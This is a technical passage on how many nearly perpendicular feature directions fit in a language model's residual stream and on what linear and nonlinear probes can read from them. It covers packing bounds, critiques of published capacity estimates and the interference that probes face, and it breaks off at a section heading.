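A second family extends the Kerdock construction. Its sign vectors come from quadratic functions of 12 bits, with one coordinate for each of the 4,096 possible strings. The difference of two such functions has an even rank $r$, which measures how many bits it effectively mixes, and the two vectors overlap by either 0 or $2^{-r/2}$. In a Kerdock set, any two different quadratic parts differ by the full rank of 12, which gives an overlap of 1/64. In 1975, Philippe Delsarte and Jean-Marie Goethals showed how to build much larger sets by allowing lower ranks. Their sets contain $2^{22}$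 quadratic parts when the differences have rank 10 or more, and $2^{33}$ when they have rank 8 or more. Combining each quadratic part with any of $2^{12}$ linear functions gives $2^{34}$ directions, or 17 billion, at an overlap of 1/32, and $2^{45}$, about $3.5\times10^{13}$, at 1/16. The number at 1/16 is 512 times what the BCH construction achieves at the same overlap.

### Delsarte's ceiling

An upper bound on the number of directions has to hold for every possible arrangement of them. The main tool for proving one is Delsarte's linear programming bound, which Salmon (2026) states in general form in *The Rate of the Delsarte Bound for Binary Codes and Spheres*. For directions, it works as follows.

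Let $f$ be a polynomial that is zero or negative at every permitted inner product, $|t|\le\mu$. Suppose also that $f$ is a combination of Gegenbauer polynomials with nonnegative coefficients and a constant term of 1. For any set of unit vectors, the sum of a Gegenbauer polynomial over all the inner products is never negative.

Now add up $f(\langle a_i,a_j\rangle)$ over all ordered pairs, including each vector paired with itself. The constant term alone contributes $N^2$, and nothing else can lower the total, so it is at least $N^2$. But pairs of different vectors contribute zero or less, and each vector paired with itself contributes $f(1)$, so the total is at most $Nf(1)$. It follows that

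$$N\le f(1).$$

Every suitable polynomial gives a valid ceiling, and the skill lies in finding one with a small value at 1. The simplest choice is $t^2-\mu^2$, scaled to have a constant term of 1, which reproduces the Welch bound. A stronger choice is $(t^2-\mu^2)K(t)^2$, where

$$K(t)=\sum_{j=0,2,\dots,m} g_j(\mu)\,g_j(t)$$

and $g_j$ is the Gegenbauer polynomial of degree $j$, scaled to have a mean square of 1 over the sphere. The ceilings for the last three rows of the table use this polynomial with $m=2$, 6 and 14. The final column contains an approximate formula that many people use as a ceiling. All figures are calculated for $d=4096$, and those in the random and greedy columns come from the Hoeffding estimates.

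| Permitted overlap | Random: at least | Greedy: at least | Explicit code: at least | Delsarte bound: at most | Asymptotic formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 ≈ 0.0156 | 1 | 1 | 8,392,704 | 8,392,704 | 7 |
| 1/32 ≈ 0.031 | 2 | 4 | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ | 5,600 |
| 1/16 = 0.0625 | 54 | 1,490 | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 1.4 × 10²² | 3.3 × 10¹³ |
| 0.1 | 28,000 | 3.9 × 10⁸ | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁴² | 1.0 × 10³¹ |

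At a width of 4096 and an overlap of 1/32, the lower and upper bounds on the number of directions that fit are only about 20% apart. They differ by a factor of 400 million at an overlap of 1/16 and by a factor of more than $10^{27}$ at 0.1, so any single capacity quoted for an overlap of 0.1 is a choice from an enormous range.

### Why the usual formula is not a ceiling at this width

The asymptotic formula comes from Grigory Kabatiansky and Vladimir Levenshtein, who in 1978 worked out how fast Delsarte's ceiling grows with the dimension when the permitted angle stays fixed. If $\theta$ is the angle whose cosine is $\mu$, and $\rho=(1-\sin\theta)/(2\sin\theta)$, their limit on the number of points is

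$$\exp\big(d\,[(1+\rho)\ln(1+\rho)-\rho\ln\rho]\big),$$

multiplied by a factor that grows more slowly than any exponential in $d$. For very large $d$ that factor hardly matters, since it is small compared with the exponential. At a width of 4096 and the overlaps in the table, it is far too large to ignore.

The first three rows show what goes wrong without it. At an overlap of 1/64, the formula gives 7 directions, but more than 8 million exist. At 1/16 it gives $3.3\times10^{13}$, slightly fewer than the Delsarte–Goethals set contains. At 0.1 no known code exceeds the formula's $10^{31}$, but the polynomial with $m=14$ only proves an upper bound of about $10^{42}$. A better polynomial might lower that bound, but $10^{31}$ is an extrapolation until someone finds one.

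Nobody improved the exponent in the upper bound for almost half a century. According to *The entrywise calculus and dimension-free positivity preservers* (2025), recent work had lowered the bound for spherical codes by only a constant factor, and only for angles below about 63°. That improvement doesn't apply to directions that overlap by 0.1 or less, which are at least 84° apart. In August 2026, an internal OpenAI model found exponentially lower upper bounds for both binary and spherical codes. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented the results with proofs that the Lean proof checker can verify.

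In the same month, Alrabiah and Guruswami (2026), in *Binary code rate bounds via classical–quantum channels*, improved the limit for binary codes with a method that looked quite different. They had shown GPT-5.6 Sol Pro a quantum-based proof of the older limit, and the model proposed the communication channel that led to the new limit. Barg (2026), in *Comments on the recent improvements of the MRRW bounds*, shows that the two binary results are the same bound and explains why. The older proof attaches one vector to each codeword and limits how many of these vectors fit in a larger space. Both new proofs attach a subspace to each codeword and move it with the codeword. The improvement for spherical codes uses a similar idea.

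In October, Salmon calculated the exact growth rate of the best bound Delsarte's method can give, with substantial help from AI models. Any further exponential improvement to the ceiling will need more than Delsarte's method. For near-perpendicular directions, Salmon's improvement is tiny. At an overlap of 0.1, the exponent per dimension falls from 0.01759504 to 0.01758891, which over 4,096 dimensions would lower the asymptotic figure by about 2.5% (calculated). The improvement is larger for more crowded codes. At an overlap of 0.5, the exponent falls by about 1%, which at this width would divide the figure by more than 200,000 (calculated).

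### The logarithm between floor and ceiling

For small overlaps, the greedy count has an exponent of $d\mu^2/2$. The exponent of Kabatiansky and Levenshtein is approximately

$$\frac{d\mu^2}{2}\left(\ln\frac1\mu+1.19\right),$$

so the two differ mainly by a factor of $\ln(1/\mu)$. At 0.1 the ceiling's exponent is 3.5 times the floor's.

Noga Alon's rank lemma, which he proved in 2003, leaves the same logarithmic gap by a more elementary argument. Start with the matrix of all inner products and raise every entry to the power $t$. The ones on the diagonal don't change, while the overlaps shrink to at most $\mu^t$. The rank can grow, but only to $\binom{d+t-1}{t}$, the number of different products of $t$ coordinates. If $t$ is large enough that $\mu^{2t}\le 1/N$, the squared entries off the diagonal add up to less than $N$. The matrix is then so close to the identity that its rank must be at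 least $N/2$, which gives

$$\frac N2\le\binom{d+t-1}{t}.$$

Garg and colleagues state the result as a minimum width of order

$$\frac{\ln N}{\mu^2\ln(1/\mu)},$$

for overlaps between $1/\sqrt N$ and 1/2. As a count for a given width, the lemma is very loose: at 0.1 and width 4096, this argument gives a ceiling of around $10^{220}$ (calculated). Its advantage is that it needs only a matrix of low rank, so it also covers features whose probe vectors differ from their representation vectors.

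The upper bound needs its logarithm when the overlap is close to $1/\sqrt d$. At exactly $1/\sqrt d$, the product $d\mu^2$ is 1, so a ceiling of the form $e^{Cd\mu^2}$ with a fixed constant $C$ would stay the same as the width grows, but the Kerdock sets have about $d^2/2$ directions. If the overlap stays fixed at, say, 0.1 while the width grows, it is unknown whether any arrangement has a better exponent than greedy placement. Salmon's October 2026 comparison still lists Shannon's rate, which is essentially the greedy one, as the achievable rate for codes. None of the 103 groups of results in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection from OpenAI's much larger release that month, has spherical codes in its title.

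### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

People who write about superposition often base their estimates on a result that William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss published in 1984. Their lemma concerns compression. Any $N$ points, in a space of any dimension, can be mapped into a space of about $8\ln N/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions in such a way that the squared distance between any two changes by a factor between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. (Here $\varepsilon$ is the permitted distortion.)

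To get nearly perpendicular directions from the lemma, we can start with $N$ exactly perpendicular unit vectors in $N$ dimensions and compress them. Their lengths and the distances between them hardly change, so they stay nearly perpendicular in the smaller space. Solving for $N$ shows that a width of $d$ is enough for about $e^{d\varepsilon^2/8}$ directions, up to a constant relating the distortion to the overlap. This lower bound is generally weaker than the one from random sign vectors.

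*Graph Embeddings via Tensor Products and Approximately Orthonormal Codes* (2022) mistakes a sufficient width for a necessary one. It uses the lemma to conclude that at most $O(e^{Cd\varepsilon^2})$ nearly perpendicular vectors fit in $d$ dimensions, for some universal constant $C$. The proof takes a number of vectors small enough for the lemma to apply and shows that they can be compressed into $d$ dimensions. This shows that this many vectors fit, but not that more can't. The bound is also false, because the Kerdock sets exceed any such limit once $d$ is large enough.

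*Optimal compression of approximate inner products and dimension reduction* (2016) studies how compactly one can store the inner products of $N$ arbitrary vectors to within $\varepsilon$, and finds a critical width of order $\log(2+\varepsilon^2N)/\varepsilon^2$. This lower limit is for a method that must work for every set of vectors. Perpendicular vectors are only one such set and may be easier to compress than the worst case, so the limit may not apply to them.

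### A capacity estimate for Llama 2 7B

*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) estimates how many directions are available in particular language models. It measures how much overlap a model tolerates, then uses a formula to convert that tolerance into a number of directions. For Llama 2 7B, which has a width of 4096, the estimate is about 40 million, which Guha describes as an upper bound.

Guha takes the tolerance from the model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the stream. It is the mean cosine between pairs of embeddings plus two standard deviations, or 0.0645 for Llama 2 7B. But the tolerance in a packing formula must be the largest overlap in the set. If the cosines followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of pairs would exceed Guha's tolerance, or nearly 12 million pairs in a vocabulary of 32,000 (calculated). Computed the same way, the tolerance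 for random directions at this width is about 2/64, or 0.031, however many there are. The model's 0.0645 is therefore not evidence of unusually efficient packing.

It is also unclear whether embeddings can stand in for features. Luisto found that the average cosine between token embeddings is 0.27 in GPT-2 and 0.44 in one version of BERT, and suggests that most embeddings are combinations of several more basic directions. If so, two embeddings may overlap because they share a feature, even if the features themselves hardly overlap. Guha acknowledges that extending the measurement from embeddings to features is a hypothesis, and excludes models with high average cosines.

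The coordinate axes of Llama 2 7B's residual stream alone provide 4,096 directions with no overlap, so any upper limit must be at least that high. Guha first tries to calculate the limit with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which gives only 8.4 directions, or 277 after Guha fits the constant to random vectors. Guha concludes that training packs directions far more tightly than chance, but both numbers are too low to be limits.

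Guha then had an optimiser push vectors apart, with between 2,000 and 32,000 vectors in spaces of up to 4,096 dimensions, and recorded the largest remaining overlap. A formula with one adjustable constant fits these results well:

$$N = d\,\exp\!\left(\frac{d\mu^2}{1.293}\right).$$

For Llama 2 7B, the first formula gives about 2.2 billion directions (calculated). The 40 million figure comes from a second formula, which has four adjustable constants and fits the same data slightly better. The two formulas agree closely on the data, but their extrapolations differ by a factor of more than 50. Even 40 million is over 1,000 times the size of the largest set Guha optimised.

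Explicit codes show that neither number is an upper bound. The Delsarte–Goethals set has $3.5\times10^{13}$ directions, nearly 900,000 times the stated limit, and no overlap above 0.0625, which is within Guha's tolerance. The BCH construction, which needs only polynomials with three coefficients, exceeds the limit by a factor of about 1,700. The one-constant formula also gives too few directions at smaller overlaps. At 1/64 it gives 8,900, while the true maximum is 8,392,704, over 900 times as many (ratios and count calculated).

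Guha measured how well one optimiser does in 5,000 steps, starting from random vectors. This may be closer to what training can achieve than an algebraic code is. Guha recommends using the capacities only to compare models, but among models of the same width the formula simply ranks them by tolerance. At width 4096, capacities run from 1.8 million for Qwen 3 235B to 133 million for Mistral 7B, entirely because the measured tolerance rises from 0.049 to 0.070.

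### How much careful placement gains

A popular argument makes the opposite error and concludes that careful placement gains almost nothing over random directions. In a random set of $N$ directions, each overlaps its nearest neighbour by about $\sqrt{2\ln N/d}$. Each direction is then given a cap that no other direction may enter, and the sphere's area divided by the cap's area is taken as the maximum number of directions. To leading order, this maximum has the same relation to the overlap as $N$ does in the random set.

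The division would give a valid upper bound only if the caps could not overlap. If two directions have to be at least 84° apart, the caps that must stay separate have a radius of 42°. The forbidden caps have a radius of 84°, and those of neighbouring directions can overlap almost entirely. Dividing by the smaller caps gives a valid upper bound, but at an overlap of 0.1 it is above $10^{700}$ (calculated). Dividing by the larger caps, as in the popular argument, gives the number of directions that greedy placement is sure to reach, which is a lower bound even though it is presented as an upper bound.

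Directions placed using an explicit code can overlap much less than random ones. With 8.39 million random directions at width 4096, a typical direction overlaps its nearest neighbour by about 0.084. In the Kerdock set, no overlap is greater than 0.0156, less than a fifth of that. The advantage shrinks as sets grow. With 17 billion directions, the Delsarte–Goethals set reduces the nearest-neighbour overlap from about 0.10 to 0.031, and with $3.5\times10^{13}$ from about 0.12 to 0.0625 (the random figures are calculated). Random placement could still be nearly optimal for extremely large sets in extremely wide streams if no arrangement beats the greedy exponent at a fixed overlap.

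A difference of this size in overlap changes the count far more, because the count grows exponentially with the square of the overlap. At a tolerance of 0.0625, greedy placement guarantees only 16,000 directions, even when cap areas are computed exactly, while the explicit code has two billion times as many. Careful placement barely changes the typical interference on a probe, so it mainly helps in the worst cases, when a probe has a close neighbour and that neighbour is active.

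## How many concepts linear probes can read at once

The packing counts limit the overlap between any two directions. But a probe picks up interference from all $k$ active features, so the number of features that linear probes can read also depends on $k$.

### A guarantee based on the largest overlap

When each probe vector equals its representation vector, with length 1, and feature values lie between −1 and 1, the interference on an active feature is at most $(k-1)\mu$, as before. For an inactive feature, which all $k$ active ones can affect, the limit is $k\mu$. To keep every error within $\varepsilon$, it is enough that

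$$k\mu \le \varepsilon .$$

If a set of directions meets this condition, no combination of $k$ features can make any reading wrong by more than $\varepsilon$. For features that are either on or off, a probe can tolerate an error of at most about $\varepsilon = 0.5$, because a threshold halfway between 0 and 1 must still separate the two cases.

At a width of 4096, with 32 active features, any two directions can overlap by at most 1/64. The Kerdock set meets this limit with 8,392,704 directions. With 40 active features, the limit falls to 1/80, and the Welch bound allows at most 11,376 directions. The table gives more cases for $d=4096$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, calculated from the explicit codes, the Delsarte bound and the Welch bound.

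| Active features | Permitted overlap | Directions the certificate can cover |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1/16 | at least 3.5 × 10¹³ |
| 16 | 1/32 | between 1.7 × 10¹⁰ and 2.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| 32 | 1/64 | exactly 8,392,704 |
| 33 | 1/66 | at most 68,608 |
| 40 | 1/80 | at most 11,376 |
| 64 | 1/128 | at most 5,461 |

The sudden drop after 32 occurs because the Welch bound takes effect only below an overlap of 1/64.

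These figures limit only what the certificate can prove, so probes may still work well on directions that fail the test. Suppose two features overlap by 0.3 and all other pairs by at most 1/64. The coherence is then 0.3, so the certificate covers only one active feature. But each probe has at most one overlap of 0.3, so with 13 active features its interference is at most $0.3 + 12/64 \approx 0.49$. A sharper test adds up the $k$ largest overlaps of each probe.

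*Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar sum to predict which combinations of concepts a language model will handle badly. The sum includes only the overlaps among concepts that a task combines, such as a fact and the language of the question. Models made more mistakes when those concepts' directions were close. Lu and colleagues argue that overlap hurts performance in practice because activations are noisy, even though perfect decoding could in theory separate even very similar directions.

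### Separate probe vectors hardly help

Shi and colleagues point out that the limits of the certificate don't rule out a better construction, such as one with separate probe vectors. But the floor on squared overlap leaves very little room for improvement if the guarantee has to cover every combination of $k$ features with values between −1 and 1.

To see this, scale every probe so that it responds to its own feature with strength 1. By the floor, at least one probe has squared responses to the other features that total $(N-d)/d$ or more. Its worst interference is the sum of its $k$ largest responses, ignoring signs, because the active features can take whichever signs make the contributions add up. If that sum is at most $\varepsilon$, the total of all the squared responses is largest when every response equals $\varepsilon/k$ (as long as $N-1\ge k^2$). Therefore

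$$\frac{N-d}{d} \le (N-1)\frac{\varepsilon^2}{k^2},$$

which is the Welch bound with $\mu=\varepsilon/k$. For 40 active features the limit is again 11,376, whatever the probe vectors. A probe can gain slightly by responding to its own feature with a strength just below 1, which raises the limit to 11,915. With more than about 134,000 features, no set of linear probes at this width can guarantee an error of at most 0.5 for more than 32 active features (all calculated). The Kerdock set reaches 32, so it is as good as possible in this respect.

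### The theorems of Garg, Kleinberg and Peng

The argument above gives a minimum width that levels off near $k^2/\varepsilon^2$, however many features there are. Garg and colleagues prove that the necessary width keeps growing with $N$. For a fixed permitted error, they show that a width of order

$$k^2\log N$$

is enough for linear probes to read every combination of $k$ features, and that a width of order

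$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac Nk$$

is necessary. Doubling the number of active features thus roughly quadruples the required width.

The first result follows from the certificate. Random sign vectors with overlaps below $\varepsilon/k$ exist once the width reaches about $4k^2\ln N/\varepsilon^2$. With a million features, 32 active and $\varepsilon=0.5$, this is about 226,000 dimensions, whereas the Kerdock set needs only 4,096. At width 4,096, the same argument guarantees a million suitable random directions only when at most four features are active (both figures calculated). The theorem correctly describes how the required width grows, but its constants give poor estimates of a particular model's capacity.

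The second result is harder to prove because probe vectors may differ from representation vectors. Even if two representation vectors overlap, a suitable probe may avoid the interference, so Garg and colleagues work with the matrix of responses $\langle b_i,a_j\rangle$ and look for a probe that responds too strongly to many other features.

The proof starts from Alon's lemma, which says that a low-rank matrix with ones on its diagonal must have a large off-diagonal entry. Applied to the whole response matrix, the lemma yields only one pair of interfering features and a minimum width of order $\log N$ that doesn't depend on $k$. But it also applies to smaller groups of features, whose response matrices also have rank at most $d$. If the width is too small, every group of $N/(4k+1)$ features contains a pair in which one feature's probe responds to the other feature with strength above $\varepsilon/k$.

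The features form a network with a point for each feature and a line between every interfering pair. Every group of $N/(4k+1)$ points contains at least one line. Turán's theorem, which limits how many lines a network can have without containing a fully connected group of a given size, here implies that there are at least $2kN$ lines. Each line stands for a strong response by at least one of its two probes, so the average probe has at least $2k$ strong responses, and some probe has at least that many.

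Finally, by the pigeonhole principle, at least $k$ of the $2k$ responses have the same sign. If those $k$ features are active together with value 1, their interference exceeds $k\cdot\varepsilon/k=\varepsilon$, so the probe fails.

### Adding a bias and an activation function

Practical probes usually add a bias to the linear reading and apply a function such as a sigmoid or a ReLU, and many only have to detect whether a concept is present. Garg and colleagues extend the lower bound to this easier task. The required width is still of order $(k^2/\log k)\log(N/k)$ when each feature only needs a threshold that separates the readings for every combination containing it from the readings for every combination that doesn't.

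The proof again uses a probe with many strong responses of the same sign. If the sign is positive, $k$ other features can lift an inactive feature's reading above the threshold. The published proof gives details only for this case, but negative interference leads to the same result with slightly different constants. It can push an active feature's reading below zero, and therefore below the threshold, which cannot be negative because the reading is zero when no features are active.

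A bias and an increasing activation function don't change which of two readings is higher, so they can separate active from inactive cases only if a threshold on the original reading could too. The same limit applies to sparse autoencoders with a ReLU encoder, because the encoder computes each entry's value from a single linear reading.

The theorem doesn't contradict the earlier example of two features on one axis, where a ReLU recovered values far better than any linear decoder. The ReLU did better on average, over inputs in which the two features were rarely active together, whereas the theorem allows no failures.

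### Nonlinear recovery needs far less width

A decoder that considers all the features together can do much better. Compressed sensing, a field that took shape around 2006 with work by Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg, Terence Tao and David Donoho, studies how to recover a long list of numbers from a few linear measurements when most of the numbers are zero. Here the long list contains the feature values and the measurements are the coordinates of the stream. A width of order

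$$k\log\frac Nk$$

is enough to recover every combination of $k$ features exactly, if there is no noise and the representation vectors are suitable.

Basis pursuit is one decoder that achieves this. Of all the lists of feature values that would produce the observed activation, it selects the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. This selection depends on the whole activation, so it cannot be split into separate probes.

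The directions are suitable if any weighted sum of a small number of them has about the length it would have if they were orthogonal. Two different combinations of $k$ features differ in at most $2k$ features, so they produce different activations if no weighted sum of up to $2k$ directions cancels out. Random directions meet the length condition with high probability at the stated width, but three directions at 120° to each other in a plane do not, because they sum to zero.

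In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference between linear and nonlinear recovery with a million features, 100 of them active. Setting the unknown constants in the formulas to 1, they estimate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical residual stream width of 4096 falls between the two.

Both estimates are rough. Their simulations suggest a constant of about 2 for nonlinear recovery, which would give 1,840 dimensions (calculated). For linear recovery, the lower bound of Garg and colleagues applies only if $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\sqrt5\,k^{3/2}/\sqrt N$, which is 2.2 in this example and far too large for a useful probe. The squared-overlap argument still applies, and for $\varepsilon=0.5$ it gives a minimum width of 38,000 (calculated). So 4,096 dimensions are still probably enough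 for the best nonlinear methods here, but far too few to guarantee linear recovery.

### A failed linear probe does not show that a concept is absent

As with the two features on one axis, a linear probe may fail on a concept that a nonlinear decoder can read. This is certain in some larger cases tested by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, who built the activations from known features. In the smallest of these, three features share two dimensions and at most two are active at once. A probe is trained to classify whether the first feature's value is above one half. Its training data contain the first feature with the second, and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. A linear probe that fits the training data well fails on the missing combination.

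They repeated the test with between 50 and 10,000 features. A decoder that knew the true representation vectors, and searched for a sparse explanation of each activation separately, was right about 97% of the time on new combinations however many features there were, so the activations always contained the information. Without the true vectors, the decoder first had to learn a dictionary. With up to 500 features, its accuracy on new combinations was 92%, compared with 83% for the linear probe. With many more features, the learned dictionary became poor and the decoder lost its advantage over the probe.

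Sparse decoding also had only a tiny advantage in a real language model. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, sparse decoding with a learned dictionary averaged 95.8% and linear probes averaged 95.6%. These tasks did not hold out any combinations of concepts, so they could not test the failure seen with artificial data. Many important concepts may also be linearly readable because this lets the next layer use them in one step.

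The opposite mistake is to treat a successful nonlinear probe as proof that the model represents a concept. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) warns that the probe may compute the concept itself from simpler features. Linear probes can mislead similarly. If a model has separate directions for "red" and "triangle", a probe along their sum may appear to have found a feature for red triangles. Intervening on the representation provides better evidence. In one case the paper describes, only nonlinear probes found a representation, but interventions confirmed that it affected the model's output.

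### Probe and representation vectors can be nearly perpendicular

Linear readout restricts the angles between probe vectors and *other* features' representation vectors but leaves the remaining angles largely free. Garg and colleagues construct sets in which almost all the representation vectors point the same way, almost all the probe vectors point the same way, and each probe vector is nearly perpendicular to its own feature's representation vector. The probes still read every combination of $k$ features to within the permitted error.

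The construction starts with nearly perpendicular unit vectors $c_1,\dots,c_N$ and two more, $a^*$ and $b^*$, and sets

$$a_i=c_i+\lambda a^*,\qquad b_i=c_i+\lambda b^*.$$

Each representation vector contains the same multiple of $a^*$, but this adds little to the probes' outputs because $b^*$ and all the $c_i$ are nearly perpendicular to $a^*$. That leaves $\langle b_i,a_j\rangle$ approximately equal to $\langle c_i,c_j\rangle$.

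With $\lambda\approx 9.95$, every vector has a length of about 10. If we ignore the small overlaps between the original vectors, the cosine between two representation vectors is 0.99, and the cosine between a probe vector and its own representation vector is 0.01 (calculated). High cosines between a model's representation vectors therefore don't show that its features are hard to read, since the high values may come from a shared component that probes can ignore.

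The construction depends on long vectors. A probe vector of length 10 amplifies residual noise tenfold compared with one of length 1. Garg and colleagues show that limiting the lengths also limits the angles. If no probe or representation vector is longer than $\gamma$, the cosine between a feature's two vectors is at least

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\gamma^2}.$$

For vectors of length at most 1 and a permitted error of 0.1, the cosine between each probe vector and its feature's representation vector is at least 0.9. A second formula limits the cosine between the representation vectors of different features to at most 0.55, or 0.15 if the permitted error is 0.01 (calculated). As the permitted error approaches zero, each probe vector must approach its representation vector, and the representation vectors of different features must become perpendicular.

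At the larger error of 0.5, the limits on length restrict the vectors much less. A unit probe vector can be up to 60° from its representation vector, and the second formula gives a value above 1, which is no restriction. The familiar picture of one direction per feature therefore requires accurate readings as well as short vectors.

### Interference on a typical input

All the guarantees so far cover the worst combination of features, but most combinations are far better. Suppose a probe's overlaps with the active features behave like those of random directions, with mean zero and variance $1/d$, independently of one another and of the feature values. The variances of the contributions then add up, so the interference has a typical (root-mean-square) size of

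$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j z_j^2}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac kd},$$

where the sum runs over the active features other than the probe's own. For 100 active features with value 1 and a width of 4096, this gives the earlier figure of 0.16. With 40 it is 0.10.

A common informal estimate, which comes from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, puts the interference from each active feature at $\sqrt{8\ln N/d}$ for $N$ features in $d$ dimensions. For a million features at width 4096, this is 0.16 per active feature, about ten times the typical overlap of 1/64. The estimate is closer to the overlap of the worst pair than to that of a typical pair. It also implies that at most $d/(8\ln N)$ features can be active together. For 100 features in 100 dimensions, that limit would be two, although perpendicular directions would allow all 100.

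The logarithm does have a place when all $N$ readings must be right at once. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that for random directions, the probability that interference on a single probe reaches $t$ is at most

$$2e^{-dt^2/(2k)}.$$

Summing this probability over all $N$ probes shows that a width of order $k\log N$ is enough to make them all accurate with high probability. With a million features, an error limit of 0.5 and a 99% chance of success, a width of 4096 allows 26 active features, compared with the four that the random construction guarantees for every combination (both numbers are calculated).

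With 100 active features, a normal approximation gives each probe a 0.14% chance of an error above 0.5. That may be acceptable for one probe, but a million probes would produce about 1,400 such errors per input. With 40 active features, the expected number falls to 0.4 (calculated). No set of linear probes for a million features can guarantee accuracy for every combination of anywhere near 40 active features, so the difficulty comes almost entirely from rare combinations.

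Vompa's result applies to any one set of active features chosen without regard to the directions, but not to all sets at once. For a typical random dictionary, a small fraction of combinations fails, and someone who knew the directions could search for text that produces those combinations. The result also covers independent residual noise, whose variance adds to that of the interference.

Real activations can break the assumptions. The formula depends on the squared feature values, so one feature ten times as strong as the others contributes as much as 100 of them. Vompa finds that a few dictionary entries in Qwen3-4B have much larger values than the rest.

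Features that occur together may also shift the probe's reading in the same direction. If 100 active features have an average inner product of 0.005 with the probe vector, a third of the typical overlap between random vectors, together they shift the reading by 0.5.

Interference also limits precision. With 100 active features, typical interference is about one-sixth of the range from 0 to 1 (calculated), so a probe can distinguish a strong feature from an absent one but can hardly measure small differences in strength. Training can reduce this interference for inputs similar to the training data.

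### Probes can cancel the interference in their training data

Suppose a model represents deception by a unit vector $a$ and fiction by a unit vector $f$ at 60° to it. A probe along $a$ outputs 0.5 whenever fiction is active without deception. If the training data include honest fiction, the probe can improve by tilting away from $f$. For example, if $a=(1,0)$ and $f=(0.5,\,0.866)$ in the plane of the two vectors, the probe vector $(1,\,-0.577)$ outputs 1 for deception and 0 for fiction.

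Suppose a feature that was never active in the training data now appears, with representation vector $(0,-1)$. It is perpendicular to $a$, so the original probe would read 0, but the tilted probe reads 0.58. The tilt that removed one source of false alarms during training has therefore created another (all values calculated).

Least-squares regression does this automatically. If the values of the target feature are uncorrelated with those of all other features, the fitted probe vector is proportional to

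$$\Sigma^{-1}a,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training activations. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ reduces the probe's response in directions where the activations vary a lot. A feature absent from the training data contributes nothing to $\Sigma$, so training has no reason to make the probe insensitive to it.

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes the same effect in logistic regression, the usual method for training probes. If another feature's direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts the probe to reduce the interference. The paper instead proposes using the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, which points along the truth direction as long as other features are equally common in both groups. It multiplies this difference by $\Sigma^{-1}$ to cancel interference only when the test data comes from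 the same source as the training data.

The two kinds of probe classified unfamiliar statements about equally well in the larger models, so the tilt did not always reduce accuracy. The tilt mattered much more when the researchers used the directions to change the model's behaviour. In LLaMA-2-13B, they trained both kinds of probe on statements about cities, then added each probe's direction to the activations for false statements. On a scale where 1 means the model confidently treats false statements as true, the uncorrected difference scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13.

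*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) makes the same distinction geometrically. The direction in which activations move when a statement changes from false to true need not be perpendicular to the boundary that best separates true statements from false ones.

Neuroscientists have a standard correction for this problem, which *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies to recordings of brain activity. A decoder may give weight to a source that carries no relevant signal if that source helps cancel noise. The correction multiplies the decoder's weights by the covariance of the recordings to find the pattern associated with the signal. For the least-squares probe above, multiplying by $\Sigma$ undoes the $\Sigma^{-1}$ and recovers the direction of $a$. If the target feature is correlated with others in the training data, the recovered direction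 will also include part of their directions.

In 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can cancel interference from as many as 4,095 other features by being perpendicular to their representation vectors. It can still detect its own feature as long as that feature's vector is not a linear combination of the others. If only a few thousand features vary in the training data, a probe may therefore have no interference on that data, even though the model represents millions of features.

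Cancelling $m$ features in random directions lengthens the probe vector from 1 to about $1/\sqrt{1-m/d}$, which increases interference from features it doesn't cancel. If 100 new features become active, each with value 1, a probe that cancels 2,048 features has a typical interference of 0.22, compared with 0.16 for a probe along the representation vector. Cancelling 90% of the 4,096 possible directions raises the interference to 0.49 (calculated). The same probe could therefore appear nearly perfect in tests on familiar text but be almost useless on text with enough unfamiliar features.

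Limited training data can also make the probe point in the wrong direction. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained probes on Llama 2 7B, which has a width of 4096, to predict the birth years of 8,000 named people. They compared each probe vector with a direction optimised to change the decade the model predicts. The probe vector from ordinary least squares was nearly perpendicular to that direction, at 84.7°. When they swapped the activations' components along this probe vector between people, the model's predictions did not move towards the other person's decade.

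The explanation lies in how least squares weights the principal components, the uncorrelated directions of variation in the activations. For a component with variance $\sigma^2$ and covariance $c$ with the target, the weight is

$$w=\frac{c}{\sigma^2+\lambda/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary least squares has no penalty. Components that hardly vary then receive large weights because of tiny covariances that arise by chance.

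With a suitable penalty, the angle fell to 26.3°, and swapping the components roughly halved the error in moving the predicted decade. The penalised probe fitted its training data less well but predicted better for new people, with an error of 0.28 instead of 0.38. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty by testing its effect on the model's output, because held-out tests do not always reveal the problem. In a small transformer, for example, an unpenalised probe predicted held-out examples better than the penalised one, even though changing the activations along the unpenalised probe's direction had almost no effect.

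## Measuring interference in a trained model

Most of the estimates so far assume that a model's directions are random or come from an algebraic code. An SAE estimates the directions that a trained model uses, and we can use these estimates to calculate how much interference the best linear probes would face. The procedure has five steps.

1. Take the decoder of an SAE trained on the layer of interest, which is a matrix with one direction for each dictionary entry. Remove entries that never fire on a large sample of text, and scale the others to length 1.
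2. Compute the overlaps between the directions, and the leverage of each one. Leverage is a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the space a feature has to itself.
3. Do the same for a random dictionary with the same number of directions and dimensions.
4. Estimate $k$ from the number of entries active on a typical token.
5. Multiply the theoretical mean-square interference by the ratio of the real dictionary's interference to the random one's.

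### Leverage and the best linear probe

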